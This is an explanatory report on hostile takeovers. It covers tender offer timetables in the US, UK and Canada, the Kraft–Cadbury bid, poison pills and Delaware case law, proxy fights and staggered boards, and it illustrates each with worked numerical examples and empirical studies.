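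A bidder that extends its offer must publish the approximate number of shares it has received so far. Both sides use these counts in their publicity, and a target may present a low figure as a rejection by its shareholders. But a count of 2% two weeks before the real deadline is almost no guide to how the holders of the other 98% will decide. A high early count can also fall, because shareholders can still withdraw their shares.

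The share price is usually more informative than the number of shares tendered so far. If the example company trades at $24.50 while the offer is $23, investors probably expect a higher offer or a rival bid, so shareholders have no reason to tender yet. If it trades at $22.50, investors probably think the offer may succeed at its present price. But if few shares have been tendered by a deadline the bidder can't or won't extend, the offer has failed.

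### The SEC staff's order of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 the staff of the SEC (2026) cut the minimum period for some tender offers from 20 business days to 10. To qualify, a bidder for another public company must have a negotiated merger agreement with the target and offer a fixed cash price for all the shares of the class. The target's board must publish its recommendation by 5:30 p.m. on the business day after the launch. The bidder must announce any change of price at least five business days before the offer closes, half the usual notice.

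The SEC staff said they wanted to address market inefficiencies, take account of better technology and reduce exposure to market swings. Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Reduces Minimum Equity Tender Offer Period to 10 Business Days* (2026) expands on the technology argument, explaining that the original 20 days allowed time for physical delivery of documents that investors can now read almost at once. Debevoise's *SEC Exemptive Order Reduces Minimum Tender Offer Period* (2026), however, raises the question of whether ten days gives investors enough time to review the documents.

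The minimum for hostile offers remains 20 days. The staff did not say why, but the likely reason is that shareholders need to hear from both sides. The board has ten business days to respond, so in a ten-day hostile offer its answer could arrive on the day the offer closed. In a negotiated deal, the board has already examined the bid and publishes its recommendation almost immediately. Delivery time doesn't explain the difference, because a hostile bidder's documents arrive just as fast. The longer period also gives the board more time to find another buyer or put up defences, although the SEC said in 1979 that encouraging rival bids was not a purpose of the 20-day minimum.

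The order's rules on rival offers fit this explanation. If another bidder announces an offer after a ten-day offer has begun, the first bidder must keep its offer open for at least 20 business days from its launch. And if a hostile offer is already pending, a friendly buyer can't use the shorter period to close its own offer first.

The order can give hostile bidders less time to break up a friendly deal. In Baker McKenzie's timeline, the friendly buyer launches its offer 15 days after signing. A ten-day offer would close around day 27 instead of day 40 to 45, leaving a rival about two weeks less to respond. The reduction may be smaller in practice. *SEC Allows Shortened Tender Offer Periods*, by Brady, Breheny and colleagues, points out that antitrust review may keep an offer open beyond the new minimum. The SEC's staff can also change or withdraw the order.

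### What the bidder has to decide

A bidder can offer cash or its own shares. Shareholders know what cash is worth, and an all-cash offer is simpler to launch, but the bidder has to find the money. A bidder that pays in shares borrows less and lets the target's shareholders keep part of any future gain, but the value of its offer moves with its share price. It must also register the new shares with the SEC. It can open the offer once it has filed the registration documents, but it can't complete the exchange until the registration takes effect. If the new shares amount to 20% or more of those already outstanding, US stock exchange rules generally require a vote of the bidder's shareholders.

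A bidder can offer to buy all of the target's shares or only some of them. At $25 a share, the example bidder would spend $1.15 billion on the 46 million shares it needs to reach 51%, compared with $2.375 billion for all 95 million it doesn't already own. A partial offer suits a bidder that is short of money or only wants control, but it leaves the bidder with minority shareholders and looks more coercive. In the UK, a partial offer needs the Takeover Panel's consent, which the Panel rarely gives to a hostile bidder seeking control.

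Nearly every bidder makes its offer conditional on reaching a majority, because it doesn't want to pay a premium for a large stake that doesn't give it control. A hostile bidder may also require regulators to approve the purchase and the board to remove its defences. Each condition protects the bidder but gives shareholders another reason to doubt that they will be paid. A US bidder can also make the offer conditional on raising the money. In the UK, a bank or other adviser must confirm that the cash is available before the bidder announces a firm offer.

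A low opening price leaves the bidder room to raise its offer, and a board may find it easier to give in if it can claim to have won an increase. In the example, opening at $23 instead of $25 could save the bidder $190 million, which would raise its gain before fees from $125 million to $315 million. If the bidder has to go to $25 anyway, it loses that saving and has also lost time. A low opening price also makes it easier for a rival to bid more. The SEC studied a sample of 153 cash offers from 1974 to 1978 and found that most involved neither a competing bidder nor a change of price, so a bidder can't assume it will need to raise its offer. Those offers are too old to be much of a guide to contests today.

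### Deadlines in the UK and a longer wait in Canada

US federal law sets a minimum length for an offer but no maximum. A bidder can extend its offer repeatedly, as Paramount did with its hostile offer for Warner Bros. Discovery, and can launch a new one as soon as an offer fails. The UK Takeover Code, by contrast, limits how long a target can be subject to a hostile bid.

Once a possible bidder has been publicly named, it has 28 days to announce a firm offer or say that it won't bid. Only the target's board can ask the Takeover Panel for more time. If the bidder walks away, it normally can't return for six months. If it makes a firm offer, it has another 28 days to publish the full offer document, and the publication date becomes day 0. Shareholders have at least 21 days to accept. Normally, the target can't publish important new information after day 39, and the bidder can't raise its price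 after day 46. By day 60 the bidder must have acceptances that take it above 50% of the votes, or the offer lapses. The target's board can agree to a longer timetable, and since 2021 the Panel has been able to pause the timetable for regulatory approvals.

A bidder whose offer for a British company lapses generally can't bid for it again for 12 months, unless the company's board consents or someone else makes an offer. A takeover plan therefore has to allow for losing a year if too few shareholders accept.

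Canada protects targets by requiring ordinary takeover bids to stay open for at least 105 days, three times the minimum before 2016. The target's board can shorten this to as little as 35 days, but does so only if it wants that bid or a competing one to go faster. The law firm Fasken explains that most friendly buyers use a different procedure, so the 105-day minimum mainly affects hostile bidders. The bidder must also win more than half the shares it doesn't already own, which in the example means more than 47.5 million of the 95 million. It must then give the remaining shareholders another ten days to accept.

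| | US, hostile | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time open | 20 business days | 21 days | 105 days |
| Limit on acceptances | None | Day 60 | None |
| Minimum time after a price increase | 10 business days | 14 days | 10 days |
| Return after a failed offer | At once | After 12 months | No general bar |

A bidder that uses all the time the UK allows takes 116 days from being named to the last day for acceptances, not counting extensions. That is slightly longer than Canada's 105-day minimum, but UK bidders don't have to use most of that time. A bidder with its money and documents ready can finish much sooner, whereas a hostile bidder in Canada can't shorten the minimum on its own.

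### Kraft's bid for Cadbury

The American food company Kraft bought Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, in 2010 after a contest that lasted about five months in public.

| Date | Event | Days since the public approach |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2009 | Kraft's chief executive proposes a deal in private | −10 |
| 7 September | Kraft announces a possible offer worth 745p a share; Cadbury rejects it | 0 |
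| 30 September | The Takeover Panel gives Kraft until 9 November to bid or withdraw | 23 |
| 9 November | Kraft makes a firm offer on the same terms, now worth 717p | 63 |
| 4 December | Kraft publishes its offer document (day 0 of the UK timetable) | 88 |
| 5 January 2010 | The first closing date passes with acceptances for about 1.5% | 120 |
| 19 January | Kraft raises its offer to 840p and Cadbury's board recommends it | 134 |
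| 2 February | Kraft has acceptances for 71.7% | 148 |
| 1 June | Kraft finishes acquiring the remaining shares | 267 |

Kraft had offered a mixture of cash and its own shares. Kraft's share price fell between September and November, so the same terms were worth 28p less. Warren Buffett, whose company was Kraft's largest shareholder, also objected to Kraft issuing so many new shares. The final offer contained 500p in cash instead of 300p, which let Kraft issue fewer shares and avoid a vote of its own shareholders.

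The 1.5% acceptance count in January was a poor guide to how many shareholders would eventually sell, because Cadbury's shares were trading above the value of the offer and anyone who wanted to sell could get more on the exchange. Four weeks later, after Kraft had raised its offer to 840p and won the board's support, it had nearly three quarters of the company. Because the board changed its position, we can't tell how many holders would have accepted 840p against its advice.

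Kraft used almost all the time the rules allowed. It made its firm offer on the last permitted day and published its offer document 25 days into a 28-day period. It raised its price 46 days after publication and won on day 60. The rules only partly explain the length of the contest, because Kraft could have bid sooner. Waiting gave it time to arrange its finances and see whether a rival would appear.

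Meanwhile, the shareholders who would decide the result were changing. Roger Carr, Cadbury's chairman, later said that hedge funds and other short-term investors had increased their stake in the company from about 5% to about 31%. Many had bought shares hoping to sell them to Kraft at a profit, so they had little interest in keeping Cadbury independent.

The Takeover Panel reviewed its rules after the contest and concluded that hostile bidders had too great a tactical advantage over targets. Before September 2011, a target had to ask for a deadline and the Panel set its length. Since then, the 28-day deadline has applied automatically. Under that rule, Kraft would have had to bid or withdraw by 5 October, five weeks earlier than it did. The Panel also banned most of the fees that targets used to promise bidders if a deal fell through. It decided not to take votes away from people who bought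 shares during a bid, although doing so would have addressed Carr's complaint more directly.

The rules on promises about jobs also changed. During the bid, Kraft said it expected to keep Cadbury's Somerdale factory open, but a week after winning, it announced the factory would close. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft, and the 2011 rules required bidders to keep to their stated plans for 12 months unless circumstances changed materially. In 2015 the Panel added a stricter category of formal undertakings, which it can ask a court to enforce.

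## Poison pills and other defences

A US bidder can buy a majority in about four weeks if the target's board only argues against the offer, but most boards can do far more. Their most powerful defence is the poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except the bidder get cheap new shares once the bidder's stake passes a limit. The bidder then owns a smaller part of the company, and its existing shares lose much of their value. A pill can block a purchase until the board withdraws the pill, a court strikes it down, or shareholders elect new directors who will withdraw it.

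### How a pill dilutes the bidder

Lawyers call a poison pill a shareholder rights plan. The board attaches a right to each share, and the right is worth almost nothing until somebody's stake passes a set limit, often 15%. The rights then become valuable to every shareholder except the bidder, whose rights become void.

Suppose the bidder triggers the pill by acquiring 15 million of the example company's 100 million shares, worth $300 million at $20 each. The company issues one free new share for each of the other 85 million. There are now 185 million shares, but the company is still worth $2 billion because the new shares brought in no money. Each share is therefore worth $10.81. The bidder's 15 million shares are now 8.1% of the company and worth about $162 million. The other shareholders have gained the $138 million that the bidder lost, or $1.62 for each share they held before.

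If each share the bidder doesn't own receives *k* new ones, a bidder with a fraction *α* of the company is left with *α* / (1 + *k*(1 − *α*)). Boards usually choose the number of new shares so that the bidder's stake falls by about half, according to a note in *Moran v. Household International* in H2O's free online casebook.

Many pills let the other shareholders buy new shares at half price instead. The table compares the two versions for the same bidder.

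| | Before | One free share each | Two half-price shares each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 185 million | 270 million |
| New money paid in | None | None | $1.7 billion |
| Value of a share | $20 | $10.81 | $13.70 |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 8.1% | 5.6% |
| Value of the bidder's stake | $300 million | $162 million | $206 million |

Selling new shares to the other shareholders at half price reduces the bidder's share of the votes more than giving them free shares, but those shareholders have to pay $1.7 billion. Boards therefore usually keep the option of issuing free shares.

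Buying a majority at once doesn't protect the bidder from the pill. Suppose it ignores the pill and buys the 62 million shares tendered at $25, bringing its holding to 67 million shares at a total cost of $1.65 billion. Issuing one free share for each of the other 33 million would cut its stake to 50.4%. Even if the company were worth $2.6 billion under its control, that stake would be worth $1.31 billion, $340 million less than the bidder paid. Under the half-price version, its stake would fall to 40.4%, and it would lose its majority as well.

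The earliest pills took effect only if the bidder merged with the target. The finance company Household International adopted one in August 1984 that let its shareholders buy $200 of the bidder's shares for $100 if the two companies merged. This "flip-over" made it ruinous for a bidder to force out the remaining shareholders through a merger, but it did not affect one who was content with a majority. James Goldsmith took control of the paper company Crown Zellerbach in 1985 without merging with it. Boards then added the "flip-in", which lets shareholders buy discounted shares in the target as soon as the bidder passes the ownership limit.

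### Why a board can adopt one in a day

Delaware law lets directors create rights to buy shares and distribute them to shareholders without a vote, as long as the charter already authorises enough shares. Many companies keep a finished draft of a poison pill ready. Zeberkiewicz (2021), in *The Delaware Court of Chancery Enjoins “Extreme, Unprecedented” Stockholder Rights Plan*, counts pills among the most effective defences a board can use on its own.

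The pipeline company Williams adopted a poison pill in March 2020, after the pandemic and an oil price war had cut its share price by about 55%. *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021), the opinion of the judge who later reviewed the plan, describes how the board adopted it. A director who was a retired takeover lawyer suggested a pill in early March. The company's law firm revised the existing draft and sent it back by 11 March. The directors discussed the idea for most of a 75-minute meeting on the evening of 18 March, before they had seen the text, and adopted the plan in a 40-minute meeting the next evening. The general counsel had recommended waiting at least a day between the meetings "to show appropriate consideration". Nobody proposed a shareholder vote, and most of the directors admitted that, before the lawsuit, they hadn't read the plan's key features.

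The board needed less than two hours of meetings to block a purchase that might take a bidder months to prepare. A bidder gains little by surprising a board unless it can exceed the ownership limit before the directors meet.

### Why bidders almost never trigger a pill

The company announces the limit, so a bidder knows how many shares it can safely buy. Crossing a 15% limit would cost the example bidder $138 million, while stopping at 14.9% would cost it nothing. A bidder can also launch a tender offer on condition that the board withdraws the pill, because the dilution normally begins only when the bidder buys the shares. Withdrawing the pill costs the target little. In 1985, for example, the cosmetics company Revlon could cancel its rights for 10 cents each. A pill therefore usually leads to negotiation, a lawsuit or a proxy fight. H2O compares the pill to mutually assured destruction,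 a threat that works only as long as nobody has to carry it out.

Selectica, a software company, did carry it out. It had $165 million of past losses that it could set against future taxes, but US tax law limits the use of such losses if large shareholders increase their combined holdings too much. The board therefore cut its pill's limit from 15% to 4.99% and barred existing holders above 5% from adding more than another 0.5% of the company, according to the Delaware law firm Bayard (2010). A competitor, Trilogy, exceeded the limit anyway.

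In January 2009 Selectica issued one new share for each right that Trilogy didn't hold. *Selectica Decision Upholds Adoption and Use of 4.99% NOL Rights Plan* (Jones Day, 2010) reports that Trilogy's stake fell from about 6.7% to 3.3%, close to the 3.5% that the formula gives. Selectica then adopted a new pill. Trading was suspended because issuing so many shares was difficult, and H2O adds that the company broke its stock exchange's listing rules.

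Varallo and Werrett (2010) call this the first pill triggered in modern memory. The low limit may partly explain why it was triggered, because a buyer who triggers a pill with a small stake risks less money. In the example company, a bidder with 5% would lose $49 million instead of $138 million. The Delaware Supreme Court approved Selectica's actions in October 2010 but declined to approve 4.99% limits in general.

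### What Delaware's courts allow

Delaware's main test for takeover defences comes from a case about a share buyback. In April 1985 Mesa Petroleum, which owned about 13% of the oil company Unocal, offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%. It planned to buy out the remaining shareholders with junk bonds that it also valued at $54 a share. This put pressure on shareholders who doubted the bonds' value to sell for cash. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back shares from everyone except Mesa, in exchange for debt worth $72 a share.

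In *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the exclusion less than six weeks after Mesa launched its offer. Courts normally leave business decisions to directors, but directors facing a takeover may be protecting their own jobs. Under *Unocal*, they must therefore first show that a good-faith investigation gave them reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. Later cases added that a response fails if it makes a takeover practically impossible or forces shareholders to accept the board's alternative. According to *The New Unocal*, the court confirmed in 2023 that *Unocal* also covers interference with shareholder votes, which it had previously judged by a stricter standard.

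Six months after *Unocal*, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld Household's pill in *Moran v. Household Intern., Inc.* (1985). The board had adopted the pill by 14 votes to 2 with no bid under way. The court applied the *Unocal* test and said the board would have to meet it again if it refused to withdraw the pill when a real offer arrived. It also reasoned that shareholders could still vote the directors out. Delaware courts have since protected shareholders' ability to do so. *Defusing the Nuclear Weapon of Corporate Governance* (2022) cites two 1998 cases in which the courts rejected provisions that stopped newly elected directors from withdrawing a pill.

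Revlon's directors also had a poison pill, but they lost in court because of what they did after they decided to sell the company. The dates and prices come from the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (Moore, 1986).

| Date in 1985 | Event | Days since the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Revlon's board adopts a pill and a share buyback | −4 |
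| 23 August | Pantry Pride, a supermarket company, offers $47.50 a share | 0 |
| 29 August | Revlon offers notes and preferred shares for 10 million of its own shares | 6 |
| 16 September | Pantry Pride makes a new offer at $42 | 24 |
| 3 October | The board agrees to sell to the investment firm Forstmann Little at $56 | 41 |
| 12 October | Forstmann offers $57.25 in return for special terms | 50 |
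| 22 October | Pantry Pride offers $58 | 60 |
| 23 October | A court blocks the special terms | 61 |
| 1 November | The Delaware Supreme Court upholds that decision | 70 |

Revlon replaced a large part of its shares with debt between Pantry Pride's first and second offers, so Revlon's bankers considered the two essentially equal, although the second was lower per share. On a comparable basis, Pantry Pride therefore raised its offer from $42 to $58 a share, or 38%, in just over five weeks.

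Forstmann's special terms included an option to buy two Revlon divisions for $525 million if another bidder acquired 40% of Revlon's shares. Revlon's bankers had valued the divisions at $100 million to $175 million more. The board had also promised not to negotiate with anyone else. It agreed to these terms partly because holders of the notes Revlon had issued in August were threatening to sue, and Forstmann had agreed to support the notes' value.

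The court ruled that once a sale or break-up is inevitable, directors stop being "defenders of the corporate bastion" and become auctioneers. *Revlon in Review* (Terrell, 2024) calls that passage perhaps the most quoted in the decision. *Revlon Duties* (2022, updated June 2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes the duty as taking reasonable steps to get shareholders the best available price. An offer alone doesn't trigger the duty. A board that never decides to sell can remain under *Unocal* and keep its pill, as the industrial gas company Airgas did against an all-cash offer from its rival Air Products.

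Williams' pill failed even under *Unocal*. It had a 5% limit, although only 2% of pills had a limit below 10%, and it counted investors as a group if they knowingly acted in parallel. If two 3% holders had each acted together with the same third investor, the plan treated all three as one holder, even if the first two had never spoken.

The directors said they wanted to stop activism during a crisis, protect the company from short-term agendas and prevent anyone from quietly building a stake. McCormick rejected the first two reasons because directors can't justify a defence by saying that shareholders would otherwise vote mistakenly. She assumed the third was legitimate but found the plan a disproportionate response.

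The judge in *Williams* struck the pill down in February 2021, three weeks before it would have expired. The director who proposed it had wanted a one-year moratorium on activism, so the ruling came too late to prevent most of it. The court in *Revlon* acted much faster because a bidder was waiting with an offer. Zeberkiewicz doesn't expect *Williams* to change Delaware law on pills much, so a bidder facing a conventional 15% pill should not plan on a court removing it.

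### The UK leaves the decision to shareholders

Once a British company's board has reason to believe that a bid is coming, the Takeover Code bars it from doing anything that could frustrate the bid unless shareholders approve. The board can't issue new shares, grant options or sell major assets for that purpose. It can't easily prepare a pill in advance either, because directors generally need shareholders' authority to issue shares and British investors expect the right to buy a proportional part of any new issue.

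The board may still criticise the offer, look for another buyer and put its case to regulators. Cadbury's directors had only these defences against Kraft, but Kraft still raised its offer. A board can therefore bargain without a veto, at least when shareholders expect a better price. It can't make a bidder wait for the next election of directors, so a UK bid usually succeeds or fails by the day 60 deadline. In Delaware the same bidder could have acceptances for 90% of the shares on day 60 and still be unable to buy them.

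### How other defences affect time and price

A white knight is a friendlier buyer that the board invites to outbid the hostile one. Forstmann was Revlon's white knight. Finding a white knight can take weeks, and a rival offer usually raises the price. If the white knight wins, the hostile bid ends, but the target still loses its independence.

Selling a valuable division can end a bid if the bidder wanted the company for that division. It can also damage the company, particularly if the buyer pays too little, as Forstmann would have done. Buybacks carry a similar risk. Unocal's board learned that its offer to buy back shares would add more than $6 billion of debt and reduce exploratory drilling. Mesa gave up its bid for Unocal soon after the court allowed the buyback.

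The target can also make a counter-bid for the bidder, known as the Pac-Man defence. In August 1982 the manufacturer Bendix offered to buy Martin Marietta, a defence company, which responded within days by offering to buy Bendix. Bendix bought a majority of Martin Marietta first, but Maryland law required ten days' notice before it could hold a meeting to replace the directors. Bendix was incorporated in Delaware, where a majority owner could act immediately by written consent. Martin Marietta could therefore buy a majority of Bendix later and still take control first. A third company, Allied, bought Bendix about a month after the first offer, and Martin Marietta stayed independent.

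Lawsuits mostly delay a bid, but a court order can end it. In 1989 the mining company Minorco had acceptances for more than half the shares in Consolidated Gold Fields, a British rival, but its offer lapsed because a US court had blocked the purchase on competition grounds. The Takeover Panel had told Gold Fields to stop litigating unless its shareholders consented, but the court's order remained in force. A target may also ask a government to intervene on competition or national security grounds, which can add months to a bid or end it.

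| Defence | Likely delay | Effect on price | When it ends the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | Until withdrawal, a court order or a new board | Often raises it | If the bidder won't wait |
| White knight | Weeks | Raises it | If the white knight wins |
| Asset sale | Little, unless a court reviews it | May lower it | If the bidder wanted the asset |
| Buyback | Little | Raises it | If the bidder can't match it |
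| Counter-bid | Days or weeks | Unclear | If either side takes control or gives up |
| Litigation | Weeks or months | Usually little | If a court blocks the purchase |
| Appeal to government | Months | Usually little | If the government refuses approval |

A board can use several of these defences at once, and the delays overlap. Revlon used a pill, a buyback, a white knight and a promised asset sale within two months, but Pantry Pride still took it over.

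### Bargaining power or job protection

A pill protects small shareholders from coercive offers and lets the board bargain for all shareholders. In the example, an increase from $23 to $25 is worth $190 million to them. Williams' advisers told its board that pills force a bidder to negotiate and give directors time to develop a better alternative.

The same veto lets directors turn down an offer of $25 a share and keep their jobs, which costs those shareholders $475 million if the price then returns to $20. H2O argues that the pill moved power from shareholders to boards, because it stops fair hostile offers as well as coercive ones. Williams' chief executive supported its pill. The director who proposed it had expected this, because the chief executive had "barely survived" an earlier attempt by activist investors to remove him.

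In 1995, Robert Comment and William Schwert tested these claims on a large sample of US companies. They found that pills did not prevent many takeovers, and that targets with pills received higher premiums. This favours the bargaining argument, but the premium data omit any bids that pills deterred. If a pill raises the average premium from 40% to 50% but deters one bid in five, shareholders gain nothing on average. Studies from the 1980s found that share prices fell by less than 1% when companies announced pills. Investors may have thought pills did little harm, or may have already expected the companies to adopt them.

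John Coates, a law professor, argued in 2000 that comparing companies with and without pills reveals little about what pills do, because nearly every board can adopt one after a bid arrives. He called this ability a "shadow pill", and bidders take it into account. The number of active US pills fell from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019, according to figures that Williams' bankers gave its board, but companies without a pill could still adopt one. A study that classified companies at the end of 2019 would have counted Williams among those without a pill, though Williams adopted one of the most restrictive on record less than three months later.

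## Replacing the board by shareholder vote

If a board won't cancel its poison pill, the bidder can start a proxy fight to elect directors who will. Votes the bidder collects in a public campaign normally don't count towards its stake under the pill, so a bidder stopped at 14.9% can still win with other shareholders' votes.

A vote also frees shareholders from the pressure to accept a bad tender offer. *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) points out that a shareholder can safely vote against a bid she thinks is too low, because if the bidder wins anyway, she can still sell to it on the same terms as everyone else.

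### From nomination to count

The bylaws of most large US companies require shareholders to nominate directors during an advance-notice window, commonly 120 to 90 days before the anniversary of the last annual meeting. The bidder must own shares by then and supply detailed information about itself, its nominees and any agreements between them. In 2021 a Delaware court let CytoDyn, a biotechnology company, reject nominations from a group of shareholders who had submitted an incomplete notice just before the deadline, leaving no time to correct it.

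The board then sets a record date, which in Delaware must fall between 10 and 60 days before the meeting. Whoever owns a share on that date can vote it, even if they sell it before the meeting. A bidder therefore has to buy shares by the record date to vote them.

Each side files a proxy statement with the SEC, setting out its nominees and arguments. Each side must file a preliminary version at least ten days before sending shareholders the final one, and the SEC's staff may ask for changes. They then write to shareholders, publish presentations and visit the largest investors.

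Until 2022, each side in a contested board election sent shareholders a proxy card listing only its own nominees, and a shareholder who voted by proxy had to choose one card. For meetings after 31 August 2022, the SEC has required a universal proxy card, which lists everyone's nominees. A shareholder can now vote for two of the bidder's nominees and give the rest of their votes to existing directors. This makes it easier for a bidder to win a seat or two by attacking the weakest directors. It helps less with winning a majority, because shareholders who want only some change no longer have to support the bidder's whole slate. A bidder using the rule must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes, so it can't campaign only among a few friendly funds.

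About two weeks before the meeting, proxy advisers publish recommendations on how to vote. These firms, mainly ISS and Glass Lewis, research votes for investors who own shares in thousands of companies. Many large investors make their own decisions, and some have begun to use AI tools to help.

Shareholders can change their votes until the polls close at the meeting. An independent inspector then checks the proxies and counts them, discarding any that a shareholder later replaced. The likely result is usually clear within hours, but a close vote can take much longer to settle. Procter & Gamble took about two months to reach a final count after a 2017 contest over a single board seat.

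Suppose the example company held its last annual meeting on 20 May and plans to hold the next one on the same date. All of its directors stand for election each year, and the bidder nominates a full slate on the last permitted day.

| Date | Event | Days since nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | The advance-notice window opens | −30 |
| 19 February | The bidder nominates its candidates and the window closes | 0 |
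| 8 March | The bidder files its preliminary proxy statement | 17 |
| 25 March | Record date | 34 |
| 31 March | Last day for the company to tell the bidder its own nominees | 40 |
| 5 April | Both sides send out proxy statements and cards | 45 |
| 6 May | Proxy advisers publish their recommendations | 76 |
| 20 May | Shareholders vote | 90 |
| 27 May | The inspector certifies the result and the new directors cancel the pill | 97 |

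The bidder's tender offer can run at the same time, so its minimum length of 20 business days doesn't add to the total. In this calendar, the bidder's one step is to nominate directors, and the vote follows about three months later.

If the bidder files its nominations on 20 February instead, one day late, the company can reject them. The bidder then has to nominate again the following January or February and wait for the meeting in May, 454 days after its late notice and a year later than planned. If its banks charge 1% a year to keep $2.375 billion available, the extra year costs about $24 million, and the company's value or the bidder's finances may change in the meantime. Bidders therefore often plan backwards from the nomination deadline.

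### Special meetings and written consent

Some companies let shareholders replace the board between annual meetings, for example by calling a special meeting. In Delaware, shareholders can call one only if the company's charter or bylaws allow it, while many other states give this right by default to holders of 10% of the votes. The bidder may have to run two campaigns, first to gather enough support to call the meeting and then to win the vote.

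The other way is written consent, in which shareholders sign a document instead of meeting. Delaware allows this unless the company's charter forbids it, and many large companies' charters do. Most other states require every shareholder to sign, which makes written consent useless to a hostile bidder.

| | When shareholders can act | Votes needed in Delaware | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual meeting | Once a year | By default, more votes than the rival candidates | The nomination deadline |
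| Special meeting | Within months | A majority of all shares to remove the old directors | Shareholders may have no right to call one |
| Written consent | As soon as enough holders have signed | A majority of all shares | The charter may forbid it |

Written consent is faster but takes more votes. Suppose the bidder holds 14.9 million of the example company's 100 million shares. At an annual meeting with 80% turnout, it needs just over 25 million of the other 65 million votes cast, or about 39%. To act by written consent, it needs the holders of just over 35 million other shares to sign. That is 54% of the same 65 million shares, if no other shareholders respond.

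In June 1995, IBM offered $60 a share for the software company Lotus, more than twice the market price. When Lotus refused to cancel its pill, IBM asked shareholders to replace all six directors by written consent. Less than a week after the offer, Lotus agreed to sell for $64 a share. The threat of a vote was enough because IBM would almost certainly have won. Special meetings can have the same effect. Rexene, a chemicals company, began talks with its hostile bidder in May 1997, two days before shareholders were due to vote on replacing its board.

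### Staggered boards

If a company elects its whole board every year, the bidder can win control at one annual meeting. A staggered board usually has three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group elected each year. If there are nine directors, the bidder can win only three seats at the first meeting, so it needs the second meeting a year later to gain a majority that can cancel the pill. In the calendar above, the wait from nomination to a majority grows from 90 days to 455.

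A bidder can sometimes get around a staggered board. If the charter lets shareholders remove directors without cause, they can dismiss the whole board at once. If shareholders can add seats and fill them, the new directors can outvote the old ones. Bebchuk and colleagues call a staggered board "effective" only if the bidder can't take either route and has to win at two annual meetings.

They calculated how long different boards could hold off a bidder with unlimited patience and the support of every shareholder. They counted the few weeks or months of a quick campaign as zero.

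| When shareholders can replace a majority of the board | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time | None | None | None |
| At the next annual meeting | None | 1 year | 6 months |
| After two annual meetings (effective staggered board) | 1 year | 2 years | 18 months |
| At a single election every three years (hypothetical) | None | 3 years | 18 months |

The averages assume that bids arrive evenly through the year. Real waits may be slightly shorter, because more than half of annual meetings were in April and May, and bids were somewhat more common in the months before then. A board elected all at once every three years would have the same average wait as an effective staggered board, but a bidder that arrived just before the election could win immediately, while a bidder facing a staggered board would have to wait at least a year.

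Winning two votes is also harder than waiting to win one. Shareholders have little reason to support a bidder at the first vote unless it has made a firm offer, which it has to keep open until the second vote. This gives shareholders a free option to sell at a fixed price a year later.

If the example company's first vote is now and its second is in a year, no firm offer would both win the first vote and make a profit. Suppose that by the second vote the shares will be worth either $28 or $12 without a takeover, with equal probability, and that the bidder can add $6 a share in either case. If it offers $25, shareholders will refuse if the shares rise to $28 and accept if they fall to $12, when the bidder would be paying $25 for something worth $18 to it. An offer of just over $28 would succeed in both cases, but the shares would be worth only $26 to the bidder on average. An offer of less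 than $18 couldn't lose money, but nobody would vote for it today, when the shares trade at $20.

If the only vote were a year from now, the bidder could wait to see what happened to the company. Depending on the outcome, it would then offer between $28 and $34 or between $12 and $18, and both sides would gain.

U.S. Surgical, a medical equipment maker, faced the two-vote problem at a smaller rival, Circon. In August 1996 it offered $18 a share in cash, nearly 70% above the market price. Circon adopted a pill with a 15% limit and had an effective staggered board. U.S. Surgical won two seats in October 1997, more than a year later, and would almost certainly have won control at the next vote in October 1998. One of Circon's directors had advised its chief executive to wait because "something will happen". In June 1998 U.S. Surgical sold itself to Tyco, a conglomerate that did not make hostile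 acquisitions, and dropped its bid. Circon's shareholders eventually sold to another company for 17% less than the original offer.

### How often targets stayed independent

Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian collected all 92 hostile bids for US companies that began and ended between January 1996 and December 2000. They read each target's charter and bylaws to see whether it had an effective staggered board, and found that 45 did. They then checked who owned each company nine months and thirty months after the bid. For the most recent bids, they used ownership in December 2000 in place of the thirty-month figure.

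| Outcome | Effective staggered board (45 targets) | Other boards (47 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent after 9 months | 27 | 16 |
| Bought by the first bidder within 9 months | 7 | 15 |
| Bought by someone else within 9 months | 11 | 16 |
| Independent after 30 months | 21 | 11 |
| Bought by the first bidder within 30 months | 7 | 16 |
| Bought by someone else within 30 months | 17 | 20 |

After nine months, 60% of the targets with an effective staggered board were still independent, compared with 34% of the others. After thirty months the figures were 47% and 23%. Several companies with staggered boards were sold between those dates, but the number bought by the first bidder stayed at seven, so bidders that kept waiting generally did not get the company.

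The researchers also adjusted the nine-month results for the size of the deal, the premium, other defences and the bidder's tactics. After these adjustments, an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%. Having a pill before the bid made no detectable difference, probably because every target without one adopted one afterwards.

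No bidder won two elections against an effective staggered board, and only the contest at Circon reached a first vote against one. In two other cases, the first bidder started a proxy fight and eventually bought the company, but both targets had already agreed to a merger with someone else, which put their boards under *Revlon* pressure to take the best price.

The study doesn't show how long these contests lasted. The waits of one to two years come from the election rules, and the outcome figures only record who owned each company on two dates. The sample has 92 bids, so a few different outcomes would change the percentages noticeably. Companies with staggered boards may have differed in other ways, although the researchers argue that most had adopted those boards before 1990, long before the bids.

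In *Takeover defenses work. is that such a bad thing?*, Gordon disputed the claim that targets with both a pill and an effective staggered board mostly stay independent, as well as the case for changing the law. The thirty-month figures partly support him, since slightly more than half of these companies had been sold by then. But the first bidder had bought only seven of the 24. Bebchuk and colleagues later answered Gordon and four other critics with new evidence that they said confirmed their conclusions.

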